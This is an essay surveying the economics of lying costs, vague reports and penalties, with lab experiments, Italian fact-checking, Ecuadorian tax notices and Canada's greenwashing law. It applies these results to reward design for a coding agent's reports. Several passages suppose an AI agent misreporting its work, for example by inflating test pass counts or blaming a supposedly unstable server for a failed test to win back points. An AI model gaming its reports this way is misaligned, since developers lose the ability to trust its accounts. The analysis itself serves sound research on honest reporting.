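Most real penalties discourage lying without preventing it entirely. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) modelled a sender who wants to seem better than they are and loses more by telling a larger lie, which is in effect a graded penalty. In the equilibria he studied, nearly all senders exaggerate, and the reader expects this and discounts their reports. A sender who told the truth would therefore look worse than they are, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

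Exaggeration can hide the true result at the top of the scale. An agent that passes 30 of 40 tests can claim 33, and a reader who knows the habit can work back to 30. But agents that pass 38, 39 and 40 may all claim 40, so the reader cannot tell them apart. As the penalty grows, this group shrinks and reports approach the truth. Kartik also let the sender stay silent without penalty. For any size of penalty, he found an equilibrium in which no sender needs to stay silent, because the reader assumes silence means the worst possible result and telling the exact truth carries no penalty either.

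Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, build on this work by separating two costs. One rises as a statement departs from its literal meaning, and the other rises as the reader's resulting belief departs from what the sender believes. Their sender chooses a report r, which is a number, to maximize:

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

θ is the true state, such as how well the program works, and s is the agent's private evidence about it. P(r) is the reader's estimate after seeing the report, which the agent wants to be high. E[θ|s] is the agent's own estimate. c sets the penalty for literal untruth, and e sets the penalty for misleading.

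The term x represents the imperfection of the language. The available words or measures don't match the state s exactly, so a literally true report would be s + x. Bertomeu and Cheynel give the example of a job applicant whose ability is s and whose grades and degrees show s + x. For the coding agent, s + x could be the test results. If one test is out of date, a program that works perfectly may still fail it. "39 of 40 pass" is then literally true but makes the program sound worse than it is. If no test covers the payment page, "all 40 pass" may make the program sound better than it is.

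A higher c ties the report more closely to s + x. The agent exaggerates less, but it also passes on more of the mismatch between the tests and the program, so the reader learns less about how well the program works. A higher e has the opposite effect. The agent loses more points when the reader ends up with the wrong idea, so it corrects for the outdated test and the report becomes more informative. The agent then exaggerates more, because readers give the report more weight and exaggerating earns a larger reward. Readers expect the exaggeration and subtract it, so it misleads nobody and the agent loses no points for it under e.

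The model's equations give exact figures for a simple case. Let the agent know the true state, let the state and the language noise each have a variance of 1, and let the noise average zero:

| c | e | Average exaggeration | Share of x passed on | Reader's remaining uncertainty | Average cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 28% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 93% | 44% | 0.27 |
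| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 28% | 5% | 0.71 |

Quadrupling the penalty for literal untruth cuts exaggeration by nearly four-fifths, but it raises the reader's remaining uncertainty from 28% to 44% of its level before the report. Quadrupling the penalty for misleading reduces that remaining uncertainty to 5%.

The penalty λ is closer to c than to e, since it applies when a test contradicts what the agent wrote. The model therefore suggests that harsh penalties can make reports less useful even when every report is a precise number. An agent under a large c recites the test results and leaves out its view that one test is obsolete, because that view might count as a departure from the record. When e is zero, though, raising c only reduces exaggeration and does not change how much the reader learns.

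Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that punishing deception very heavily while tolerating some literal untruth makes reports almost fully revealing with the smallest loss to the agent. A tiny c with any positive e would also make reports almost fully revealing, but only with enormous exaggeration and unlimited expected penalties. They note that a sender who could stay silent would probably do so. Even the best combination of the two separate penalties leaves the agent in the example about 1 point worse off on average. An extra penalty for statements that are both untrue and misleading can bring that loss close to zero, because the developer can then reduce the penalty for untruths that deceive nobody.

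These results depend on a reader who knows how much exaggeration to expect. A developer using an agent for the first time does not know this, and would take an inflated report at face value. The model also has no upper limit on reports, but an agent with 40 tests cannot claim 41, so Kartik's problem at the top of the scale would return. A grader can apply c by rerunning the tests, but to apply e it must know what the reader came to believe. It could have a second model interpret the report and compare that interpretation with the log, but the developer might read the report differently.

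## Laboratory experiments on lying, vagueness and fines

In the payoff model, an agent switches to the safe report with the highest payoff once lying is no longer worthwhile, and a suspicious reader can make the payoff from vagueness low. Economists have tested both ideas on people, mostly students playing for a few euros. They give one player private information and a reason to misreport it. Because the experimenters know the truth, they can count every lie, including those the other player could never discover.

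### Lies that one card cannot expose

In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) had participants in Lyon play project managers and investors. The manager looked at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported the number of stars to the investor. The investor had 100 tokens and could keep them or invest them all. The computer then turned over one of the three cards for both players to see. An investor who had invested ended up with 300 tokens if the card showed a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager received 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 if not, whatever the card showed.

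Because only one card is turned over, some lies are riskier than others. The card exposes a false announcement of three stars every time if the manager has none, two times in three if the manager has one, and one time in three if the manager has two. A manager who falsely announces two stars runs no risk, because both a star and a blank are consistent with that number. Tergiman and Villeval call this a deniable lie. It is as precise as any other announcement, so a specific number is not necessarily checkable.

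In one version of the game, 84 participants changed partners at random in each of 27 rounds. In the other, 78 participants kept the same partner throughout, so an investor who caught a lie could refuse to invest with that manager again. Investors in fixed pairs invested in only 16% of rounds after an exposed lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that exposed nothing. With changing partners, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. An investment was worth 200 tokens to the manager, so getting caught in a fixed pair cost the manager about 94 tokens on average in the next round alone.

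The table covers managers who lied at least once, and gives the proportion of opportunities in which they told each kind of lie:

| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing partners | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces three stars, has none | Certain | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Announces three stars, has one | 2 in 3 | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Announces three stars, has two | 1 in 3 | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lie | None | 52.1% | 46.7% |

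The difference in deniable lies is not statistically significant. In fixed pairs, these lies rose from 35.9% of opportunities in the first nine rounds to 55.2% in the last nine. Among managers who lied at all, 47.4% of those in fixed pairs told only deniable lies, compared with 8.6% of those who changed partners. In fixed pairs, managers who told only deniable lies earned an average of 203 tokens a round, while other liars earned 172.

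Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people "simply hide their lies better" when their reputation is at stake, but their figures are more favourable to punishment than this suggests. Untrue announcements fell from 50.4% of the total with changing partners to 30.5% with fixed ones. Among managers with no stars, announcements of three stars were 24 percentage points less common in fixed pairs and truthful announcements were 27 points more common, while deniable lies barely differed (45% against 42%). The pattern was the same among managers with one star. These averages cannot show whether some people moved from detectable lies to deniable ones while others moved from deniable lies to the truth. But for the group as a whole, truthful announcements replaced lies that the card could expose, and deniable lies stayed about as common.

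This did not make investors better off. They earned about 155 tokens a round with fixed partners and 152 with changing ones, and would have earned about 165 if they had known the truth.

Deniable lies can be detected over many rounds. An honest manager would announce two or three stars in half of all rounds, or 13 or 14 times in 27. Managers in fixed pairs did so 72% of the time, or in about 19 rounds, and an honest manager would reach 19 only about 3% of the time. Investors could see the history of announcements, but a suspicious run of good news had little measurable effect on whether they invested. A grading program could easily calculate how unlikely such a run was if it kept records across many reports and knew how often good results should occur.

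### Silence under the threat of punishment

Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009), in *Enjoy the Silence*, let senders stay silent, whereas Tergiman and Villeval's managers had to announce a number. A computer chose one of two payoff tables at random and showed the choice only to the sender. The sender could name the true table, name the false one, or pay a fee to stay silent, which was 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.5 in others. The receiver then chose between two actions. The right one gave the receiver 5 points and the sender 1, and the wrong one reversed these payoffs. A sender who cared only about points would never pay the fee, because a message that is true half the time is free and gives the receiver no more information than silence.

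In a second version, the receiver saw the result, which showed whether the sender had lied, and could then reduce both players' earnings to zero. Every lie was therefore detected, and the only uncertainty was whether the receiver would punish. The researchers ran both versions at both fees, with 240 students in Maastricht, and analysed the last 40 of 50 rounds.

Receivers who had believed a lie punished the sender 47% of the time at the low fee and 42% at the high fee, although punishing meant losing their one remaining point. They were much less likely to punish when they had disbelieved a true message, which also left them with one point.

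Once receivers could punish, the proportion of messages that were true rose from 52% to 65% at the low fee and from 54% to 57% at the high one. This makes it look as if punishment mainly produced honesty. But these percentages leave out the rounds in which the sender stayed silent. Including those rounds gives approximately the following:

| | Truth | Lie | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fee, no punishment | 46% | 43% | 10% |
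| Low fee, punishment possible | 50% | 27% | 22% |
| High fee, no punishment | 48% | 41% | 10% |
| High fee, punishment possible | 46% | 36% | 18% |

At the low fee, lies became 16 percentage points less common, and increased silence accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. At the high fee, increased silence accounted for the whole drop in lies, and truthful messages also became slightly less common. This is clear evidence that students replaced lies with silence, though a few of them contributed much of the effect. Seven of the 120 students who played with punishment never sent a message.

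At the low fee with punishment, silence was also the most profitable choice. It earned senders an average of 2.64 points, compared with 2.28 for lying and 1.73 for telling the truth. Telling the truth earned so little partly because punishment had made receivers more trusting. They believed 77% of messages when they could punish and 55% when they could not, and a sender whose true message is believed gets only 1 point. At the lower level of trust, telling the truth would have earned about 2.8 points. The game is an unusually hard case for honesty because the receiver's gain is always the sender's loss. A developer can avoid this conflict by rewarding admissions, which raises *a* in the payoff model.

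Each student played both roles, and those who nearly always punished lies as receivers were also more truthful and more often silent as senders. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz think some of these students stayed silent because they disliked lying, while less scrupulous students did so to avoid punishment.

Besides staying silent, senders can pretend not to know the answer. Tergiman and Villeval cite a 2017 experiment by Kiryl Khalmetski, Bettina Rockenbach and Peter Werner that gave senders this option. Introducing punishment did not increase truth-telling in that experiment.

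### Vagueness without any punishment

People may also prefer vagueness to lying when nobody can punish them. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) paired a leader with a follower, who could each contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, middling or high. At the middling value, both players did better if both contributed, but each did better still if only the other contributed. A leader therefore had a reason to contribute and claim that the value was high. Such a lie could leave both players better off than honesty, which may have made lying easier.

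In one treatment, the leader had to name a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values, as in "middling or high", or send a blank message. When the value was middling, leaders reported it as follows:

| Leader's message | Single values only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A single false value | 72% | 32% |
| Several values or a blank | – | 40% |

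Vague messages replaced more than half of the precise lies and, on average, none of the precise truths. Each treatment had only 32 participants, in four groups, so the match between the two figures for truth is partly luck. The fall in lying is more reliable because it is statistically significant. Leaders contributed while falsely claiming a high value in 43% of cases under precise language and in 18% when they could be vague.

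When the value really was high, leaders usually said so. A vague message was therefore a sign of bad news, as the unravelling argument predicts. But followers who saw the leader contribute also contributed 71% of the time after "middling or high" and 79% of the time after a blank message, not significantly less than the 87% after a claim that the value was high. They may not have taken the vague words at face value, since they also contributed 74% of the time when a contributing leader openly said that the value was middling. They seem to have copied the leader's action and paid little attention to the message.

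Leaders in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' study could choose from a menu of messages, so some may have picked vague ones because they expected them to work better than lies. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, removed that choice. They ran three online experiments with a total of 3,615 people, using a wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments. The sender earned £2 if the receiver guessed red and £1 otherwise, while the receiver earned £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. Some segments were hidden from the sender, so an evasive message could have an innocent explanation.

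A sender who saw a blue segment could tell the truth or send one randomly assigned alternative: a direct lie ("The segment is RED"), a false claim not to know, silence, or a partial truth ("The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE"), which was true of the wheel as a whole. After adjusting for senders' beliefs and backgrounds, the researchers found that people offered the partial truth were 13 percentage points more likely to deceive than people offered the direct lie, and people offered silence were 12.5 points more likely. False claims of ignorance, which are also lies, were not significantly more popular than direct lies.

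Money doesn't explain the preference, because senders expected receivers to be more likely to guess red after a direct lie than after silence or a claim of ignorance, and they were right. Compared with a direct lie, silence made receivers about 25 percentage points less likely to guess red, and a partial truth about 13 points less likely. Yet receivers thought senders were equally likely to deceive in every case. They seem to have responded to how firmly a message pointed to red rather than to how much they trusted the sender.

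In a second experiment, Alempaki and colleagues told senders that the receiver would later learn whether they had known the colour, but did not fine anyone. Overall deception was 8.5 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and senders stayed silent in 45% of cases, down from 54%. They still chose the partial truth more often than the direct lie, by 11 points. Exposure alone therefore deterred some people, although this experiment ran seven weeks after the first and people were not randomly assigned between the two.

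Alempaki and colleagues attribute the preference for evasion to the psychological discomfort of lying, including guilt and the fear of looking dishonest. This part of the human evidence transfers least well to language models, because a training score does not include guilt. A model may have picked up similar habits from human writing, but it could lose a preference for evasion learned that way if direct lies scored better.

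### Whether readers see through it

If receivers were fully suspicious, senders would gain nothing from silence or vagueness. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested this in *Spin Doctors* with 158 participants in Munich, using a game in which lying was impossible. The sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and earned more if the receiver guessed high, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. In the flexible version, the sender could announce any range that contained the true number. In the precise version, the sender had to reveal the exact number or say nothing. Each participant played 15 rounds in the same role.

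Senders in the flexible version quickly found the best way to mislead. When the number was 2, for example, their most common message was "between 2 and 5". A receiver as suspicious as Grossman's buyers would guess 2, while one who took the message at face value would guess 3.5, the middle of the range. Guesses clustered at exactly these two points. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, but the true number was only about an eighth of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they hardly ever guessed the middle, but vagueness remained profitable because of the other 43%.

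Senders disclosed less often when they had to be precise, revealing something in only 51.5% of rounds, compared with 75% under flexible language. Those with a 0 or 1 almost never revealed their number, while 40% of those with a 2 and more than 80% of those with higher numbers did. Unravelling therefore began with the highest numbers, as Grossman and Milgrom argued it would, but stopped about halfway down. Receivers also overestimated the hidden numbers, guessing about 1.7 on average when the true average was about 1.25.

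The less sophisticated receivers still made significantly smaller errors under the precise rule, because silence misled them less than a flattering range did. For all receivers together, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders had played as the theory recommends. They chose this restriction after seeing the data, which makes the result weaker evidence, but it was a sensible way to remove senders' mistakes. In 11 rounds of the precise version, a sender with a 5 pointlessly kept quiet, and each time this led to a large error. An agent trained on thousands of reports is less likely to make that mistake than a student in a 15-round game.

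Receivers also became more sceptical as they saw the results of earlier rounds, and senders adjusted. A developer who reads an agent's reports but rarely learns how the work turned out would not get this practice.

In another experiment, allowing vagueness had the opposite effect. *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) used numbers from 1 to 5 but let senders lie. The receiver wanted to guess the number, and the sender wanted a guess two higher than the truth. Senders could name only a single number in the basic version, while in the richer one they could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". The 42 students, at Clemson University in South Carolina, played both versions.

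In the basic version, where senders could give only precise numbers, 51% of messages claimed the maximum of 5, and the true number behind those claims averaged 3.28. When senders could also give ranges, 34% of messages claimed a 5, and the average true number behind them rose to 3.58. For claims of 4, the average rose more, from 2.53 to 3.36. Receivers responded by trusting a claimed 5 more. Ranges made up 45% of messages, and 57% of them contained the true number. In the basic version, only 15% of messages were true when the number was below 5.

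Wood's explanation is that some would-be liars chose vague messages instead of precise claims. Someone with a 1 who would otherwise have claimed a 3 could say "1, 2 or 3", which is misleading but true. A larger share of precise claims then came from people with something good to report, so those claims were more informative. Wood also estimated that about a quarter of the students were moderately honest, willing to mislead but reluctant to lie outright if they had an alternative. Receivers seem to have been more trusting partly because the larger set of messages was harder to reason about.

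Wood points out that the two results are compatible because Deversi and colleagues studied disclosure without lies. A vague message in their game can replace only a true precise message or silence, while in Wood's game it can also replace a lie. This suggests that the value of allowing vague reports depends on the penalty already in force. If an agent lies freely, giving it a vague option may make its remaining precise claims more reliable. If a large λ has already eliminated most lies, the situation is closer to the one Deversi and colleagues studied, and further vagueness mainly replaces precise truths.

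### The size of a fine and the chance of paying it

None of the experiments described so far compares a small fine with a large one. Tergiman and Villeval's fixed pairs and Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's second game both add a punishment where there had been little or none. Alempaki and colleagues change only whether the receiver finds out. The other three change the language senders can use and involve no punishment. The experiments therefore show what people turn to when lying becomes less attractive, but not whether they turn to it more readily under a penalty of 20 than under a penalty of 2.

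To test directly whether people respond to a rare, heavy fine as they do to a frequent, light one with the same average cost, experimenters must vary the size of the fine and its probability separately. The economists Katharina Laske, Silvia Saccardo and Uri Gneezy did this in 2018 in experiments on unethical behaviour.

The probability of a fine also depends on the people who impose it. In another laboratory study from 2018, Eberhard Feess and colleagues found that higher fines can make punishers reluctant to punish. Suppose a developer raises the penalty λ from 4 to 20, and human graders become so worried about penalizing a true claim that they reject only one in ten false claims instead of five. The average deduction for a false claim is still 2 points, but nine in ten false claims now earn full marks. The size of the penalty would not affect the verdicts of a program that reruns tests.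 It might affect those of a model trained to imitate human graders, if those graders had been lenient when the stakes were high.

Laboratory penalties are also mild compared with those a training reward can impose, because experimenters can seldom take away more than participants have earned. In Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's game, a successful lie earned 5 points, a punished one earned 0, and silence averaged about 2.5. These payoffs correspond to a λ of about 1 in the payoff model, where silence earns 0 and a successful claim earns 1. In the earlier example, an agent that was 90% sure of its claim did not switch to vagueness until λ reached 11.

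The payments were small too. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's students earned about €9 for an hour, and a successful deception in Alempaki and colleagues' game was worth £1. Many people will give up sums this small to feel honest, and about half of Alempaki and colleagues' senders told the truth although they expected to earn less by it. Tergiman and Villeval note that people lie more in games of this kind as the stakes rise, so larger rewards might produce more deception than these experiments found. The experiments are even weaker evidence of how people would respond to a ruinous penalty.

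The senders in these games also nearly always knew the truth, so those who chose silence or a vague message were hiding something. The games therefore cannot show how many probably true claims a severe penalty would suppress. To measure that effect in people, an experimenter would have to fine senders for honest mistakes as well as for lies.

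## Politicians, taxpayers and companies under checking

Fact-checkers penalize honest mistakes as well as lies, because they report a false claim whether or not the politician believed it. Tax authorities and consumer-protection agencies also check people and companies with far more to lose than a student's €9. These cases are therefore closer to a training reward than the laboratory games are, but they are harder to interpret because no one raised a penalty while holding everything else constant. Instead, either the chance that a false claim would be exposed changed, or the burden of proof did.

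### Italian members of parliament

For *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organization, for 16 weeks in 2021. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament and collected every statement the main Italian news agencies attributed to them. In each of ten weeks, software picked out the statements specific enough to check, and Pagella Politica identified the incorrect ones, meaning those it considered half false or worse. The researchers then drew one politician at random from those who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and one of that politician's incorrect statements. They never drew the same person twice, so Pagella Politica checked only ten of the 55.

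Pagella Politica published each verdict on a Monday and tagged the politician in two tweets. The researchers also advertised a video of the fact-check around the parliament building, so that unchecked politicians would know about it too. One verdict concerned Rampelli, a member of parliament who had valued the Alitalia airline brand at €1 billion when estimates put it at €50–70 million. In slides from 2023, Mattozzi and colleagues contrast this with his statement a day earlier that most of the government's covid measures had been "deadly for our economy", which their software classed as uncheckable.

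The table shows how the ten politicians' output changed relative to the others' after a fact-check:

| Statements per politician per week | Before | Change | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | ±0.29 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | ±0.56 |
| All checkable | 1.73 | −0.42 | ±0.76 |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | ±6.6 |

Incorrect statements fell by more than half, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Mattozzi and colleagues also report the fall as about a quarter of a standard deviation, which sounds smaller because a few politicians made far more incorrect statements than the rest. The probability that a politician made at least one incorrect statement in a given week fell by 23 percentage points, from 33%. The probability of making at least one checkable statement fell by 15 points, from 63%, but that result could easily be due to chance.

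The number of correct statements did not change noticeably, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise or fall of half a statement a week. A rise that large would more than replace the lost false statements. The slides also report a ten-week pilot from autumn 2020, in which incorrect statements fell by 0.40 a week and checkable statements by 0.80. If both figures are right, correct statements must also have fallen by about 0.40 a week, so fact-checking may have suppressed some true claims too.

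Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians replaced incorrect statements partly with silence and partly with unverifiable language. Their averages support the first claim better than the second. Only about 3% of what these politicians said was checkable to begin with. If total statements fell by 6.5 a week and checkable ones by 0.4, uncheckable ones fell by about 6. The uncheckable share rose slightly, from 96.7% to 97.1%, only because checkable statements fell proportionately more. The figures would be the same if politicians simply spoke less and dropped their false claims first, though some may well have swapped a false number for a vague complaint.

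Neither response involves admitting a mistake. Michael Dobbs, who founded the *Washington Post*'s fact-checking column, wrote in 2012 that candidates rarely conceded one, but stopped repeating the falsehood in perhaps 20–30% of the cases he had checked. In the payoff model, a politician's reward for an admission is probably negative, so there is little reason to expect one.

### Why the politicians reacted

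Pagella Politica rarely returns to the same politician. It had criticized 31 of the 55 politicians before the experiment, but only 11 of them more than once, with a median gap of 98 days. A politician it had just checked therefore had no obvious reason to expect another check soon. A reminder that fact-checkers exist does not explain the result either, because the advertisements also reached the other politicians, and party colleagues of the ten did not change their behaviour.

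Mattozzi and colleagues also doubt that the ten politicians had made honest mistakes and learned to be more careful. Those whom Pagella Politica had already criticized in the past year should have learned this already, yet they reacted more strongly than the others. The researchers favor the explanation that each public correction does a politician more damage than the one before, as voters or party leaders lose patience. If so, the penalty for the next false claim went up while the detection rate stayed the same, and the experiment would be indirect evidence that the severity of the penalty matters.

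That reading depends on very few people. Only two of the ten had received a negative fact-check in the past year, and those two had made about 8 of the group's 20 incorrect statements in the three weeks before the checks began. The researchers had no measure of how much a correction harms a politician, and they say they could not formally test whether the ten expected more checks.

The main result is more reliable, though it comes from only ten checked politicians, nine of whom belonged to populist parties, compared with 56% of the others. Everyone eligible for the draw had also just made an incorrect statement, and people tend to do better after a bad week even if nobody checks them. To allow for this, Mattozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,100 times, pretending that Pagella Politica had checked other eligible politicians instead. Incorrect statements fell in these imaginary groups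 too, but on average by less than half as much as among the politicians it really checked, and never by as much. Comparing the ten only with others who were eligible reduces the estimated fall from 0.38 to 0.27 incorrect statements a week. The researchers found similar effects in the pilot and in a third dataset without random selection, bringing the total number of checked politicians to 20.

### Warning letters to American legislators

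An earlier experiment found that politicians warned about fact-checking were less inaccurate and showed no sign of going silent. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler (2014, *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*) randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine American states into three groups. They sent one group three letters warning that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact was active in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. Each letter included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and a third received nothing.

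By election day, PolitiFact or someone quoted in the press had questioned the accuracy of 5 legislators in the warned group (1.3%) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The warning seems to have cut public criticism by about half. But only 27 legislators were questioned in total, and the difference is statistically significant only because Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of a fall. The letters could only change what legislators believed about the chance and consequences of exposure, since they did not add fact-checkers or make a bad rating more damaging.

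The warned legislators appeared in about as many news articles as the others and had websites of about the same size, so Nyhan and Reifler concluded that the letters had changed what legislators said without silencing them. In a footnote they acknowledge that legislators might instead have made fewer specific claims. Their measure could not detect this, because it counts false claims that somebody noticed. A legislator who used to say "the governor cut 4,000 teaching jobs" when the true number was 400 could avoid criticism just as well by switching to "the governor has failed our children" as by correcting the number.

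Mattozzi and colleagues avoided this problem by recording everything their politicians said. A developer who tracks only how many false claims the grader catches has the same problem as Nyhan and Reifler, and would also need to count the checkable claims in each report.

### Ecuadorian firms and the line nobody could check

A firm filling in a tax return has to put a number in every box, so it can't be vague the way a politician can. But it can move the falsehood to a box that is harder to check. A false number there resembles the deniable lies in the card game.

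Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority emailed to firms in 2011 and 2012. Each notice asked a firm to correct an earlier tax return because it had declared less revenue than the authority calculated from the records of the firm's customers, banks, credit card companies and customs. The notices about 2008 returns did not mention an amount, while those about 2009 and 2010 returns stated the authority's figure.

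Most firms ignored the request. Between 11% and 19% filed a correction, depending on the round. Some firms had never received the email. The authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive. The detection rate had risen sharply, but for a firm that expected no punishment, the average penalty was still close to zero.

When the notice stated the gap between a firm's declared revenue and the tax authority's figure, firms that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the gap, and more than a third of those filing corrections matched the authority's figure exactly. When the notice gave no amount, they raised it by only 36 cents per dollar. The authority's figure was a minimum, because its records missed most cash sales to consumers. So firms admitted little beyond what they knew the authority had found.

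These firms then offset most of the added revenue by declaring higher costs, which reduced the extra tax they owed because Ecuador taxes profit. They raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. On average, a firm that filed a correction added $86,036 in revenue, $80,184 in costs and $1,851 in tax. The most common adjustment was to "Other Administrative Costs". Firms also changed items such as legal and consulting fees more often than production costs, which are easier to verify. In all, the tax authority collected about $2 million through the notices. If the firms that corrected their 2009 and 2010 returns had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else, those two rounds alone would have raised about $23 million.

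Some of the added costs were probably real. The authority chose firms for audit partly by looking for low profits relative to revenue, so a firm could attract less attention by under-declaring both revenue and costs. If it later had to declare more revenue, it would have genuine undeclared costs to add. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all returns for 2009 and 2010 declared lower costs than other firms' records showed. But 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, which is hard to do by accident, and added costs tracked added revenue closely even for sums of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carrillo and colleagues concluded that at least some of the new costs were likely fake. They had no randomly chosen comparison group, but firms that received no notice almost never amended their returns, so the notices clearly prompted the changes.

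A coding agent could respond in the same way if a developer pointed out that the log showed a failed login test. It could admit the failure but add that the test server had been unstable, which the log may not confirm or rule out. If the developer scores the report on how well the work seems to have gone, the agent regains most of the points it lost by admitting the failure.

Harsher punishment would have persuaded more Ecuadorian firms to reply, but the tax authority would still have needed an expensive audit to tell real costs from invented ones. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments could limit deductions to costs that are easy to verify. A firm that could not document a cost would then lose the deduction, and the authority would not have to show that the cost was false.

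### Canada's law on environmental claims

Canada made a similar change for environmental advertising in June 2024, when Bill C-59 amended its Competition Act. Companies must now properly test claims about a product's environmental benefits before making them. The bill also required companies to support claims about the benefits of a whole business, such as "we are carbon neutral", with proper evidence gathered by an internationally recognized method.

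Beaulieu, Fairley-Beam and Lemarié, in *Green Trust or Green Hush?* (Canadian Competition Law Review, 2025), explain why false claims of the second kind had been so hard to punish. If a mining company called itself the "least carbon-intensive in its industry", a challenger using the older general ban on misleading claims would have to estimate the emissions of the company, its suppliers and all its competitors, then show that the advertisement was likely to influence ordinary people. Companies already had to test claims about how well a product performed or how long it lasted, but not claims about their own image. Sood (2025), in *Bill C-59*, counts only two interventions by Canada's Competition Bureau over environmental claims since 2015, one against Volkswagen and related carmakers over emissions tests and one against the coffee company Keurig over the recycling of its pods.

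The penalties can reach C$10 million for a first violation, three times what the company gained from the deception or, if nobody can work out the gain, 3% of its worldwide revenue. But the courts could already fine companies for deceptive marketing, and a company that proves it took reasonable care faces only an order to stop. The law mainly shifted the burden of proof. It was also likely to raise the detection rate, because from June 2025 it let outside parties such as environmental groups take cases directly to the Competition Tribunal, which rules on them.

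Many companies withdrew claims before anyone had used these powers. Sood found that by September 2024 at least 34 companies, or 15% of those in Canada's main share index, had removed environmental disclosures from their websites or attached disclaimers to them. Most were in the energy sector. The count includes companies that added disclaimers but left their claims in place, and Sood did not compare these companies with similar ones outside Canada. Royal Bank of Canada later dropped its goal of C$500 billion in sustainable finance by 2025 and said the law had restricted its ability to report several measures of progress.

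Companies seem to have become vaguer as well as quieter. In National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, Conor Chell, a KPMG Law lawyer whose clients include energy companies, said that the vast majority of companies had removed or substantially revised their disclosures, and that some had since published new ones "in a scrubbed or sanitized manner". This is one adviser's impression rather than a count, but it matches what the payoff model predicts.

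### Whether the silence was a loss

The Macdonald-Laurier Institute's *Canada's Greenwashing Amendment* (2025) describes a "dramatic silencing effect" that brought consumers no benefit, and calls for full repeal. Businesses had predicted this effect. Sood analysed 204 responses to a public consultation and found that 173 warned of unintended consequences, mainly that companies would disclose less and invest less in sustainable projects. The largest number came from the mining, oil and gas sector, which had an interest in a weaker law.

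Wren Montgomery, a business professor whose research on greenwashing helped inform the law, takes the opposite view in Corporate Knights' *Are corporate claims of 'greenhushing' just more greenwashing?*. Montgomery argues that many of the companies that went quiet had merely stopped making claims they could not support. Methods for measuring most environmental impacts are well established, so a company with good evidence could have published it. Montgomery also cites research suggesting that more than half of green claims are misleading. If that is right, a law that removed mostly misleading claims would leave consumers better informed even if no company said anything new.

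Montgomery and colleagues had earlier interviewed more than 50 wine producers that kept quiet about their environmental work. All but two held a recognized certificate, such as an organic one, so they could have proved their claims. They said they kept quiet mainly because the market already contained so much greenwashing that customers would take them for greenwashers too, rather than because of legal risk. This suggests that removing false claims might eventually encourage true ones, but the evidence comes from a single industry and concerns silence that began without a law like Canada's.

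The argument that silent companies had nothing to show is a version of Grossman's. It works only if proof is cheap and everyone knows what counts as proof. In Sood's analysis, 140 responses described difficulties in complying, including the cost of gathering evidence, which falls hardest on smaller firms. The Competition Bureau published its final guidance in June 2025, a year after the law took effect. During that year, a company with good evidence could doubt that its method was sufficiently recognized, and this doubt had the same effect as a risk of false alarms.

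If the estimate that half of green claims mislead is right, the other half may not, and a company that takes down an entire sustainability report removes both. Royal Bank's target for 2025, for example, may have been little more than a promise, but outsiders needed the bank's measures of progress to judge whether it was keeping that promise. To find out whether the silence was an improvement overall, someone would have to sample the withdrawn claims and check how many the companies could have supported. Neither Sood's count nor Montgomery's essay does this, so an improvement is plausible but unproven.

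### The law in 2026

The government partly accepted the companies' complaints. In its November 2025 budget, it said the rules had "created investment uncertainty" and had in some cases slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment, according to *Budget 2025*, a bulletin from the law firm BD&P. An amending act, Bill C-15, came into force on March 26, 2026. According to the law firm Osler (2026), it removed the requirement that evidence for claims about a whole business follow an internationally recognized method. It also stopped outside parties from taking cases to the Tribunal under that provision.

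Companies still bear the burden of proving such claims with adequate and proper evidence. Outside parties can still challenge claims about products and use the general ban on misleading claims, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act* notes. When the firm published that update in November 2025, outside parties had been able to bring cases for five months, but none had brought one over greenwashing. Companies therefore pulled back because of what they feared might happen.

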